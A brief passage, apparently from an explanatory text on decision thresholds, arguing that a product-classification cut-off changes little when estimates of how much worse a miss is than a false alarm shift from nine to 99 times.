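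It is hard to estimate how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, especially when a miss could mean a disaster that has never happened. But the cut-off isn't very sensitive to these estimates. If a critic insists that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, not nine times, the first cut-off in the table moves from 4.9 to 3.9. Two officials who disagree this much may still classify most products the same way.
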